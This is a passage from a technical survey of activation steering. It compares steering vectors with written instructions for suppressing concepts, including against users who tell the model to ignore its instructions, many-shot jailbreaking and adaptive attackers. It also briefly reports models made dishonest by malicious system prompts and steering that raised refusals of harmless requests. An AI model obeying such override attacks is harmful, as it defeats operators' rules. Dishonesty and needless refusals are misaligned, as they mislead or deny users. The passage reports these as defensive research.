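Operators also want to keep things out of a model's answers, such as a competitor's name or a banned topic. Wu and colleagues ran their steering vectors in reverse to see whether a vector that adds a concept can also remove it. When users simply asked for the concept, an instruction in the prompt suppressed it better than the vector on every model. When users also urged the model to ignore its instructions, the vector did better in four of six comparisons, with the widest margin on the largest model.

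### Reversing the vector and the score

When the steering factor α is negative, the edit h + αw subtracts the vector w, so suppression needs no further training. RePS trains its negative direction by nulling, but these tests use subtraction. Wu and colleagues tried this only with steering vectors, not with LoRA or LoReFT.

The concept score also has to be reversed. The judge rates the concept as before, but the formula replaces C with 2 − C, so this term is 2 for an answer with no trace of the bridge and 0 for an answer built around it. An answer that mentions the bridge once in passing (C = 1) and gets full marks on the other two ratings scores 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

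This test would be too easy on ordinary requests, because a model explaining how to sort a list in Python rarely mentions the bridge anyway. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each AlpacaEval request to ask for the concept, so the user wants the bridge that the operator has forbidden. The prompting baseline works as in AxBench, except that the instruction now forbids the concept.

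### When users only ask for the concept

| Suppression score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, language modelling | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting outscores RePS by 0.19 to 0.60. On the Gemma 2 models, RePS scores slightly lower than the language-modelling objective in all four columns. On the Gemma 3 models it scores higher, and closes 32 per cent of the gap with prompting on the 12B and 29 per cent on the 27B. When the task was to add a concept, it closed only 4 and 13 per cent of the gap.

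It is unclear why the two model families differ. The negative term in the RePS loss, which trains for suppression, does not readily explain the difference, because the loss has the same term on Gemma 2, where it brought no benefit, and the printed formula gives that term very little weight.

Prompting also scores lower on the Gemma 3 models than on the Gemma 2 models, although it scored higher on Gemma 3 when the prompt asked for a concept. A model that follows instructions better also follows the user's request for the bridge better. Gemma 3's longer answers may contribute too, since the concept has more chances to appear in them.

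### Twenty rules that a program can check

For the tests with hostile users, Wu and colleagues switched from topics to 20 rules about form, such as answering only in Spanish, using only capital letters or including at least four hashtags. For each rule, they trained a vector to make the model follow it, then subtracted that vector. A short program scored whether the answer followed the rule, while a language model still scored how fluent the answer was and how well it addressed the request.

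In the attack, the user's message directly asks for the forbidden format and tells the model to disregard instructions against it. Wu and colleagues chose the steering factors using the same rules without the attack, so they didn't tune the vectors to resist it. The table compares the RePS vector with an instruction placed before the user's message.

| Model and layer | Instruction, no attack | Instruction, attack | RePS vector, no attack | RePS vector, attack |
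|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 1.039 | 0.808 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.983 | 0.557 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 1.124 | 0.952 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.960 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.769 | 0.427 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| 27B | 0.774 | 0.275 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The instruction's score under attack falls steadily as model size increases, from 0.774 on the 2B model to 0.275 on the 27B. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models following instructions more readily, including the attacker's. On the 27B model, the vector keeps 76 per cent of its score under attack, while the instruction keeps 36 per cent.

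On the 2B model, though, the instruction keeps 92 per cent of its score and the vector at most 78 per cent. The vector also ends up with a lower score than the instruction at layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model. Wu and colleagues' claim that the vectors were more robust across all four models holds only if the operator picks the better layer.

In the columns without an attack, the vector already beats the instruction on these rules, so part of its lead under attack isn't due to robustness. The instructions may have been poor. One of the templates for writing them reuses wording from the topic experiments, so the model is told to avoid content related to the rule, which is an unclear way to forbid capital letters.

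Placing the instruction after the user's message helps when there is no attack, raising the score on the 9B model to 1.220, above the vector's 1.124. Under attack, it does worse than placing the instruction first, scoring 0.320 on the 9B model, 0.171 on the 12B and 0.135 on the 27B. In the one attack example that Wu and colleagues print, the user tells the model to ignore instructions that come later, so this attack seems to target that placement.

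RePS beats the language-modelling objective in five of the six comparisons under attack, but in only one of the six without an attack. This could mean that RePS vectors generalise better to unfamiliar prompts, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But the comparisons cover only 20 rules, each vector was trained only once, and several of the differences are below 0.1.

### A long run of bad examples

The second attack, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with up to 200 questions and answers that all break the operator's rule, so that the model continues the pattern. Wu and colleagues tested it on the 12B model. They edited only the last 100 tokens of the prompt and the tokens of the answer, which left most of the bad examples untouched.

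The vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the examples, and about as well as one placed after them. It is unclear why the later placement works here but failed against the direct attack, since the printed example of this attack also includes an instruction to ignore whatever follows.

With the later placement, the model also often repeats the operator's instruction at the start of its answer, which is a problem if the operator wants to keep it secret. A vector contains no text for the model to repeat.

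### An instruction without a system role

The operator's instruction in these experiments is called a system prompt, but the models had no separate system role. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Gemma 3 and earlier versions recognise only two roles, user and model, and system-level instructions go inside the user's turn. The operator's rule and the attack therefore both reached the model as user text, and the format didn't mark either as taking priority.

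Newer models often have such a ranking, known as an instruction hierarchy. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model should follow a user's request only where it doesn't conflict with the system message, but models can still give the user's request too much weight. Gemma 4 has a separate system turn, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about formatting, wording and style, which are similar to the 20 rules. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the role made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system message's influence grew with model size. The decline from 0.774 to 0.275 may therefore occur only in models without a system role, and a rerun on Gemma 4 could give quite different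 results.

Results in the same paper suggest that an edit could also reinforce an instruction instead of replacing it. When the system message and the user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but steering it along a direction related to the conflict raised its compliance with the system message from 0.132 to 0.530. The test covered only four conflicts.

### Why a user can't argue the edit away

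*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which uses steering to make a model's reasoning harder to copy, gives the basic argument for robustness. An instruction is in the same context as the user's text, so the user can contradict it. A user who controls only the input has no direct access to the model's activations. The user's words change h in the formula, but the operator's code adds the same αw regardless of what the user writes.

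*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) converted prompts into steering vectors, and the vectors outperformed the original prompts. The paper suggests that a prompt's signal may weaken as it passes through the layers, though an operator can also tune a vector's strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) showed that steering also works on larger models. It restored good behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B when a malicious system prompt instructed them to be dishonest or dismissive.

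A user can't switch the edit off, but they may be able to outweigh it. In the earlier toy example, subtracting 5 took the San Francisco question's bridge coordinate from 4 to −1. If a user's insistence raises the coordinate to 9, subtracting 5 leaves 4, the question's original value. The layers above the edit also keep responding to the rest of the context.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a case where text does weaken an edit. They steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In 3.8 per cent of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. Adding one line that told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised this to 14.8 per cent. Without that line, the Gemma 2 models recovered in less than 1 per cent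 of cases.

The model seems to restart because it reads its own output. An unsteered copy given the same off-topic text as the start of its answer corrected itself even more often. A user can't change the vector, but can tell the model to check what it has written. These experiments added a concept, so they don't show how easily a user could undo suppression.

### Attackers who adapt

Neither of Wu and colleagues' attacks changes in response to the defence. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent attacker, a language model that proposes text to append to every request and keeps only the proposals that work. The added text is meant to remove a concept that the operator wants in the answers. The figures are concept ratings from 0 to 2, before and after eight proposals.

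| Model and method | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DiffMean vector | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| SmolLM3-3B, DiffMean vector | 0.55 | 0.41 | 75% |

Castillo and colleagues warn that the share kept makes weak methods look better than they are, because they have little to lose. The vectors also finish ahead in absolute terms, but at the strength used on Qwen, the vector had already cut the combined rating for fluency and instruction-following to 0.92, compared with 1.70 for prompting. The prompts were again part of the user's turn, and the tests didn't include RePS vectors.

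Another of their results suggests that text instructions are not inherently fragile, because training can make them much harder to override. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 361,000 conversations in which the prompt named a concept and the reply contained it. An instruction to this model kept 85 per cent of its score under the same attack, finishing at 1.41. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, still overrode the instruction for 21 of the 47 concepts that the instruction had successfully steered.

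### What an operator has to weigh

The evidence for RePS vectors comes from two known kinds of attack and 20 rules. On the 12B model, the vectors did well at suppressing a foreign language, emojis and exclamation marks, but poorly on passive voice, past tense and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues think the first group is easier because it is further from the model's usual output, so the vector learns more from the training examples.

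The checking programs are partly responsible for the low scores. A single passive verb in an answer earns the full concept rating, and so does a single past-tense verb. For the all-lower-case rule, the rating depends on the share of words in lower case. If that share is 85 per cent in an ordinary answer, the concept rating is 1.7 and the reversed rating 0.3, so an otherwise perfect answer can score at most 0.69. These checks lower the scores of prompts as well as vectors, but they make the averages a poor guide to how often suppression fails.

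Bao and colleagues provide some independent support. In their test with opposing user text, prompting was also the weakest method, and full-sequence vectors trained with a preference loss were the most robust.

The main objection to using a vector is that prompting does better on ordinary concepts when nobody attacks the instruction. How much this matters depends on how many users attack it. Suppose the direct attack reduced the 27B scores for ordinary concepts by the same proportions as it did for the rules. Prompting would fall from 1.258 to about 0.45, and the RePS vector from 1.031 to about 0.79. The vector would have the higher average only if at least 40 per cent of the users who ask for the concept also attack the instruction. On the 12B model, the same calculation gives a threshold of more than 70 per cent.

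An average is the wrong measure for an operator who can't tolerate even one failure, such as a leaked secret. But a vector that scores 0.734 out of 2 under attack doesn't guarantee zero failures either.

The vector may also affect requests unrelated to the concept. When Bao and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards a concept with a full-sequence preference vector, the model's accuracy on a short arithmetic test fell from 93 to 4.2 per cent, while prompting lowered it to 88.6 per cent. Subtracting a vector may do less damage, but an operator would have to check. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors computed from activation differences changed how often jailbreaks succeeded and made models refuse harmless requests more often.

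Wu and colleagues tested instructions and vectors separately, but an operator could use both. The instruction would handle users who merely ask for the concept, and a weaker vector might then be enough to suppress it in some cases where a user overrides the instruction. The operator could also apply the vector only to requests that look like attacks. This would avoid lowering the quality of other responses, but it would depend on a detector that attackers could try to evade.

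## Editing only a few prompt tokens: PrOSV and prefix steering

The vector that cut Gemma-2-9B's arithmetic accuracy to 4.2 per cent acted on every token in the prompt and the output. At ICML 2026, Bao and colleagues presented an edit that acts on only four tokens, all in the prompt. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 1.102 on AxBench, compared with 1.060 for prompting. It also harmed the model's arithmetic far less than a full-sequence vector did, but more than a written instruction did.

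### Four tokens

PrOSV (prompt-only steering vector) adds the usual αv at one layer, but only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. In Gemma, all four tokens are part of the chat format rather than the user's question. The first two mark the start of the text and the start of a turn. The last two are the word "model" and a line break, which come just before the answer.

PrOSV works mainly through attention. While a model processes a prompt, each layer computes and stores a key and a value for every token. The keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes a later one, and the values are what the later token receives. An edit after layer 10 changes the four tokens' keys and values in all the layers above. The model uses these keys and values throughout the answer, so the edit keeps affecting the answer after the code that applied it has stopped.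 Editing the last prompt token also has a more direct effect, because the model predicts the first word of the answer from that token.

Prefix tuning, an older method, also steers through the prompt, by adding trained artificial tokens to it. PrOSV instead changes the activations of tokens already in the prompt, as LoReFT does. *ReFT* inspired PrOSV more directly than prefix tuning did, according to *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, a blog post on PrOSV.

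Bao and colleagues compared placements on ten concepts per model. For each placement, the table gives the best steering score and the best concept rating found in a search over training settings, so the two figures may come from different runs.

| Tokens edited | 9B, steering score | 9B, concept rating | Qwen, steering score | Qwen, concept rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
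| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First four | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Editing the whole prompt puts more of the concept into the answer than editing both the prompt and the answer, so steering doesn't require editing the answer. But editing the whole prompt lowers the steering score, because it disturbs the question contained in the prompt. Editing only the tokens at both ends of the prompt leaves most of the question intact. It is less clear whether editing four tokens or eight works better, since differences of 0.03 on ten concepts could easily be noise.

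The attention weights fit this account. With a full-sequence vector, some attention heads in Gemma-2-2B almost stopped attending to the words of the question and attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. With PrOSV, the pattern stayed close to that of the unsteered model. This comparison used only one question, about baking a cake, and steered towards one concept, so it illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

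The two placements also need different vectors. The cosine similarity between a PrOSV vector and a full-sequence vector for the same concept was below 0.25, so an operator can't simply take an existing full-sequence vector and apply it to fewer tokens.

### Learning the strength along with the direction

Wu and colleagues sampled the steering factor during training and then chose one for each concept by testing 14 values. Bao and colleagues instead trained the factor, α, together with v and used the learned value unchanged.

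This doesn't make any new edit possible, since αv is a single vector however one splits it. It changes how training moves. One step changes the product by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

where Δα and Δv are the changes in the factor and the direction. The aim is for all three terms to stay at a useful size as models get wider, neither vanishing nor blowing up. Since Adam moves each number by roughly its learning rate, each entry of the third term is about the product of the two rates, which has to stay constant as the width n grows. If one rate doubles, the other must halve.

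Bao and colleagues satisfy this by making the factor's rate proportional to √n and the direction's rate proportional to 1/√n. Suppose that rates of 10 and 0.04 work well at a width of 2,500. At a width of 10,000, √n is twice as large, so the rule gives rates of 20 and 0.02:

| Width | √n | Factor's rate | Direction's rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

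The initial values follow the same pattern. α starts at a multiple of √n, and the entries of v start at a multiple of 1/√n.

The rule doesn't supply the multiples, so a search still has to find them. The search results support the rule only loosely. For PrOSV with the SimPO loss, the search selected a factor rate of 20 and a direction rate of 0.04 on both Gemma models, and 10 and 0.08 on Qwen. The product is 0.8 each time, as the rule requires, but Qwen is the widest of the three models and has the lower factor rate and the higher direction rate, the reverse of what the √n scaling predicts. With the language-modelling objective, the product was 0.4 on two models and 0.004 on the third. The models are too similar in width for a real test. Between the two Gemma models √n grows by only a quarter, while neighbouring factor rates in the search are two to ten times apart.

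In practice, the factor should start fairly large and be updated faster than the direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the selected settings start α at 192 and v at a length of about 2.8, so the first edit has a length of about 540, compared with about 96 for the full-sequence SimPO vector. An edit to four tokens apparently needs to be much stronger than an edit to all of them.

Other researchers have used a similar range of strengths. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) steered a Gemma model with difference-in-means vectors, using factors of up to 50 for the last prompt token alone, 5 for the whole prompt and 3 for every token. But it also used factors of up to 50 when editing all the answer tokens and none of the prompt, so the range of strengths doesn't depend only on the number of edited tokens.

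Learning the strength saves the operator from testing factors for every new vector, but it adds one more training setting to tune. Bao and colleagues estimate that the extra tuning takes up to 768 runs and is offset by the savings after 55 vectors. Their estimate counts a complete training run as equal to testing one factor. A SimPO vector can take eight minutes to train on the smallest model, so the true break-even point could be quite different.

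### How much comes from the loss and how much from the placement

All the edits in this table have learned strengths. SimPO here means the positive term of RePS, without its suppression term. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 (0.23) | 1.060 (0.24) |
| Full-sequence, language modelling | 0.736 (0.38) | 0.821 (0.40) | 0.919 (0.37) |
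| Full-sequence, SimPO | 0.769 (0.35) | 0.886 (0.36) | 0.982 (0.32) |
| PrOSV, language modelling | 0.758 (0.38) | 0.859 (0.38) | 1.049 (0.36) |
| PrOSV, SimPO | 0.803 (0.37) | 0.905 (0.38) | 1.102 (0.34) |

(The Gemma prompting scores come from *AxBench*. The 0.23 comes from a rerun by Bao and colleagues, which scored 1.079.)

Changing the loss from language modelling to SimPO raises the score by 0.03 to 0.07 on every model, whichever tokens the vector edits. Editing four tokens instead of the full sequence raises it by 0.02 to 0.04 on the Gemma models and by 0.12 or 0.13 on Qwen. So on Qwen, the choice of tokens adds about twice as much as the choice of loss, and PrOSV trained with the language-modelling loss scores within 0.011 of prompting.

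On Gemma-2-9B, PrOSV still scores 0.170 below prompting, only slightly closer than RePS, which scored 0.183 below. On Gemma-2-2B, PrOSV scores 0.105 above prompting, but several other edits had already beaten prompting on that model.

The 0.042 lead on Qwen could easily be chance. The comparison used only 100 concepts, and the standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The gain from placement on Qwen is more convincing, at about two and a half standard errors. Each vector also came from a single training run.

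The vectors are also less consistent than the prompt, as the standard deviations show. On Gemma-2-2B, the ten concepts on which PrOSV scored lowest with the language-modelling objective were all about code or mathematics, such as end-of-comment markers and underscores in variable names, although these subjects make up only a third of the list. Seven of the ten scored zero. This fits Wu and colleagues' suspicion that edits do worse on such concepts because AxBench trains and tests the edits on different kinds of request.

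The prompt's score on Qwen is oddly low, slightly below its score on Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, while prompts on the Gemma 3 models reached about 1.5. Bao and colleagues conclude that prompting has reached a plateau, but they limited answers to 128 tokens, while Wu and colleagues allowed longer ones on Gemma 3. On a different test with answers of up to 512 tokens, the prompt on Qwen scored 1.472, so the tie may hold only for short answers.

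### What steering does to reasoning

That other test measures whether a steered model can still perform ordinary tasks. Bao and colleagues steered each model towards 50 concepts, one at a time, while it answered questions from tinyMMLU, a small version of the MMLU knowledge test, and tinyGSM8K, a small set of arithmetic word problems. Each prompt included five worked examples, which brought the arithmetic prompts to about 1,000 tokens.

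The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the user asks the model to leave out the concept.

| Method | tinyMMLU accuracy | tinyGSM8K accuracy | Steering score on tinyGSM8K | Steering score when the user objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.472 | 0.125 |
| PrOSV, SimPO | 59.2% | 79.2% | 1.077 | 0.775 |
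| Full-sequence, SimPO | 39.2% | 6.9% | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| The same at 80% strength | 49.0% | 25.9% | – | 0.716 |
| The same at 50% strength | 62.1% | 77.6% | – | 0.141 |

Applying a steering vector to the full sequence leaves the model almost unable to solve arithmetic word problems. Each step in solving a problem depends on the ones before, and the vector disturbs the model at every token. PrOSV reduces accuracy by about 18 percentage points, while prompting reduces it by fewer than four. Training PrOSV with SimPO instead of language modelling makes little difference to its accuracy on any of the models.

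Some of the lost accuracy comes from the scoring. When the concept was programming, the steered model sometimes wrote a correct Python program instead of working out the number, and the test counted this as wrong. The same scoring rule also lowers the prompt's accuracy, so it doesn't explain why PrOSV does worse than the prompt.

The 6.9 per cent should be read alongside the bottom row, where a full-sequence vector at half strength preserves about as much accuracy as PrOSV. On Gemma-2-9B, the half-strength language-modelling vector scores 75.2 per cent on arithmetic, against 68.4 for PrOSV. Much of the damage therefore comes from the strength of the edit, and an operator could avoid it by using a weaker vector. How much this would reduce ordinary steering performance is unknown, because there are no AxBench scores for the weaker vectors.

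The evidence for the placement comes from comparing PrOSV with the vector at 80 per cent strength. PrOSV is better on knowledge, arithmetic and keeping to the concept when the user objects, the only three measures available for both. On Gemma-2-9B, it is better on arithmetic and against objections but slightly worse on knowledge.

### Longer prompts and users who object

On the arithmetic problems, prompting also steers better than either kind of vector, on every model:

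| Steering score on tinyGSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.029 | 1.333 | 1.472 |
| PrOSV, SimPO | 0.389 | 0.581 | 1.077 |
| Full-sequence, SimPO | 0.696 | 0.746 | 0.903 |

On AxBench, the four edited tokens were about a quarter of the prompt. Here they are one token in 250, and the concept is mostly missing from the Gemma models' answers. On Gemma-2-2B, PrOSV's average concept rating is 0.36 out of 2, although its answers are relevant and fluent. Accuracy on that model still falls from 79.0 to 50.3 per cent. Prompting does better on both, with a concept rating of 1.12 and an accuracy of 61.0 per cent. So on a small model with a long prompt, PrOSV can harm reasoning while adding little of the concept to the answers.

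Qwen's concept rating held up at 1.02, enough for PrOSV to overtake the full-sequence vector. Bao and colleagues suggest that larger models respond better to prompt-only edits. That is plausible, but the test can't separate size from model family, because Qwen is both the only large model and the only one from its family. Even a 1,000-token prompt is short by current standards.

In the test with objecting users, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each request to tell the model to avoid the concept. For example, one user asks for a list of places to visit in November without any reference to night-time. The steering score is still higher when the answer includes the concept, so an answer that obeys the user counts as a failure. This measure is right only if the operator's rule should override the user's request, as with a compulsory safety warning.

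Prompting fails almost completely by this measure, scoring between 0.08 and 0.13 on the three models. PrOSV with SimPO scores 0.457 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.601 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.775 on Qwen, and the full-strength full-sequence vector scores higher on all three. The full-sequence vector keeps acting on the answer as the model writes it, whereas PrOSV edits only the prompt, so its edit competes for attention with the user's objection.

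The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage. The operator's instruction came directly before the user's request in the same turn, so the model received two contradictory instructions of equal standing and mostly followed the later one. Qwen has a separate system role, but the system message contained only the default text.

PrOSV's remaining advantage, lower computation, hardly matters. Bao and colleagues calculate that it needs 37 times less computation than a full-sequence vector, because it edits only four of the 148 tokens in a 20-token prompt and 128-token answer. But the full-sequence vector accounts for less than a millionth of the model's total computation. A 100-token instruction does add noticeably to the computation needed to read a 20-token question, though Stanford NLP calculated that its share becomes negligible in long contexts.

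### When a vector can stand in for a prompt token

PrOSV and a written instruction both affect later tokens through attention to the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) examines when the two can have exactly the same effect. It begins with a single attention head and compares adding one token p to the end of a prompt with editing the prompt's existing last token t.

For the token it is currently processing, a head computes a query q. It gives each available token j a weight

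aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √dₖ)

where kⱼ is the token's key and dₖ is the length of the keys. The head's output is the weighted average of the values vⱼ:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Adding the token p adds one more weight and one more value. An edit to t can have the same effect if it changes the weight of t to aₜ + aₚ and its value to the weighted average of vₜ and vₚ.

Suppose t has weight 1 and value 2, p has weight 3 and value 6, and the other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 0. With p in the prompt, the output is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/8 = 2.5. Without p, an edit that gives t a weight of 4 and a value of 5 produces the same output, (4 × 5)/8 = 2.5.

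A single vector has to change both the weight and the value of t. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists if some direction changes t's weight for this query without changing t's value. One can then set the value first and use that direction to correct the weight. This condition is mild because activations normally have many more entries than a head's values, so many directions don't affect the value.

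### Why the match gets worse

The vector in the theorem is built for one query, but each new token in the answer has its own query. In the example, a later token's query might give t and p a weight of 1 each. The pair's average value is then 4, but the edited t still has a value of 5 because a fixed edit can't adjust its value to the query. Even if the total weight is correct, the output is 10/6, or 1.67, with the edit, compared with 8/6, or 1.33, with p in the prompt.

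With one added token, the match is guaranteed to hold for a new query only if two quantities stay the same: the weight of p relative to t, and the factor by which the edit multiplies the weight of t. Each rules out one direction in which the query can change, so if the keys have 128 entries, at least 126 directions remain. If the query moves in a ruled-out direction, the error is at most proportional to how far it moves.

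With a longer instruction, more relative weights have to stay fixed. Bao and colleagues' steering prompts averaged 93 tokens, and a prompt of that length could rule out up to 94 of the 128 directions. An instruction of 127 tokens could rule out all of them. Editing more tokens has the same drawback, because they all get the same vector and their weights relative to one another also have to stay fixed.

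Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The number of safe directions shrank with more prompt tokens or more edited tokens, and the error grew with the query's distance from the safe set. The mismatch also tended to increase with the number of tokens. These measurements used the model's real attention, including the normalisation and position information that the proofs leave out.

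### What the proofs leave open

The theorems assume that the model's other activations stay fixed and that the head receives the same query whether the prompt has an extra token or an edited one. In a running model, either change at one layer alters the activations, and so the queries, at later layers. Once the two versions generate different words, their contexts also differ. An exact match in one head therefore doesn't imply that the two versions write the same answer.

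Several heads at the same layer are already a problem, because each may need a different vector but a token has only one activation to edit. Zhu and Zhu construct a small example with two heads in which a vector can match either head separately, but no single vector matches both. The example's symmetry forces the two entries of the edited activation to be equal. Both outputs would need a size of 0.42, but with equal entries neither can exceed 0.37.

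Matching every head fully isn't always necessary, because a layer adds the heads' outputs together and their errors can cancel. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that they cancel in a trained model.

Computing the vector also requires the activations of the prompt it is meant to replace. A different question or query generally needs a different vector, so the theorem doesn't provide a reusable edit for a concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge". For a safety instruction on OLMo, the calculated vectors pointed partly in the same direction as difference-in-means vectors. This makes it reasonable to try difference-in-means vectors on a single token, but it doesn't show that they reproduce a prompt.

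### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu call their practical method prefix steering. It applies a difference-in-means vector only to the last prompt token and sometimes the first few tokens of the answer. Unlike PrOSV, it doesn't require training the vector for this shorter edit.

The experiments tested edits of one and five tokens on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks concerned behaviour: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive and being polite. The other two required the model to solve a mathematics problem and present the final answer in a given format, either inside a box or as plain text. The layer and strength were chosen on 50 separate examples to give the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy.

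In these tests, editing only a few prompt tokens often kept much of the control of full-sequence steering while preserving more of the model's accuracy. Editing one token generally preserved more accuracy than editing five, but gave less control. Gradually fading the steering vector, or adjusting its strength to the text, sometimes gave more control but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy.

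Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency. An instruction also has to overcome a competing influence when a user pushes back.

The prompts were very simple, though. The politeness prompt was "Respond politely and respectfully", and the wording wasn't tuned as the steering layer and strength were. The behaviours are also easier targets than AxBench's out-of-place concepts. Difference-in-means vectors scored only about 0.3 on AxBench even when they acted on every token, so success on politeness doesn't mean that steering one token would be enough for an unrelated concept.

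Zhu and Zhu also calculated how much stronger a short edit has to be. If a head's attention weights stay roughly constant, a vector on one token can replace the same vector on several, provided its strength rises in proportion to the attention it has to make up for. For example, if two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength. This may help explain why PrOSV starts from such a large edit. However, the calculation covers only a single step, and copying a full-sequence vector too closely could cause the damage that a short edit is meant to avoid.

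It is still unclear how editing one token can affect a line the model writes hundreds of tokens later. For refusals, the text the model has already generated may explain the effect. In one example, the edit led the model to begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed. The format of a final answer is harder to explain this way, because a long stretch of reasoning comes first. The edited token's stored keys and values could carry the effect instead.

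Zhu and Zhu's experiments can't separate these explanations, but a simple test could. Researchers could let the edited model write the first part of an answer, recompute all the stored keys and values without the edit, and let the model continue. If the rest of the answer kept the requested format, the effect would come from the text already written, and if the format reverted, the effect would depend on the edited keys and values.

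## Learning from what a prompt does inside the model: PSR and HyperSteer

If a written instruction steers better than a trained edit, one could try to copy what the instruction does. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how an instruction changes a model's activations and trained small edits to reproduce the change. Its best edit beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector, and roughly matched prompting on both models for concepts in the training data. Neither method uses a preference loss, so the results also help show whether that loss limited the earlier edits.

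### Measuring what an instruction changes

Suppose a model with the instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge has written an answer about sorting a list in Python. Heyman and Vandeputte's method runs that answer through the model twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it. The answer's tokens are the same in both runs, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. For answer token i at a given layer, the difference is

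Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation gives the prompted one, so an instruction amounts to a complicated edit of the activations that depends on the whole context. A steering vector would approximate this edit well if Δᵢ were about the same for every token.

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The large differences tended to occur at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. Δᵢ was similarly uneven for other models and traits.

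For three personality traits on three models, Heyman and Vandeputte also separated each layer's own contribution from the difference that had built up by that layer. In eight of the nine combinations, the layer used for single-layer steering was either the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. For most of these combinations, earlier researchers had picked that layer because steering worked best there. Lee and colleagues' survey left unexplained why steering vectors work best in the middle layers. These results suggest that it is because most of the instruction's effect has built up by then, so a single vector can reproduce much of it.

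### An edit with its own strength at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte call their edits Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models. A PSR edit adds one direction w, like a steering vector, but computes a separate strength for each token from that token's activation:

h → h + α λ(h) w

λ(h) = ReLU(u · h + b)

Training determines w, a second vector u and the number b, while the operator still chooses the steering factor α. Suppose u · h + b is −2, 0.5, 3 and −1 on four successive tokens. With α = 1, the edit adds nothing to the first token, 0.5w to the second, 3w to the third and nothing to the fourth. Doubling α doubles the edits to the second and third tokens and still adds nothing to the first and fourth, whereas doubling the factor of an ordinary steering vector strengthens the edit to every token.

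Without the ReLU, PSR's edit would be a rank-1 LoReFT edit. Both read one direction and write along one, and both have 2d + 1 parameters per layer. So PSR's edit isn't much more powerful than those in the earlier experiments. It differs mainly in where it acts and in its training objective.

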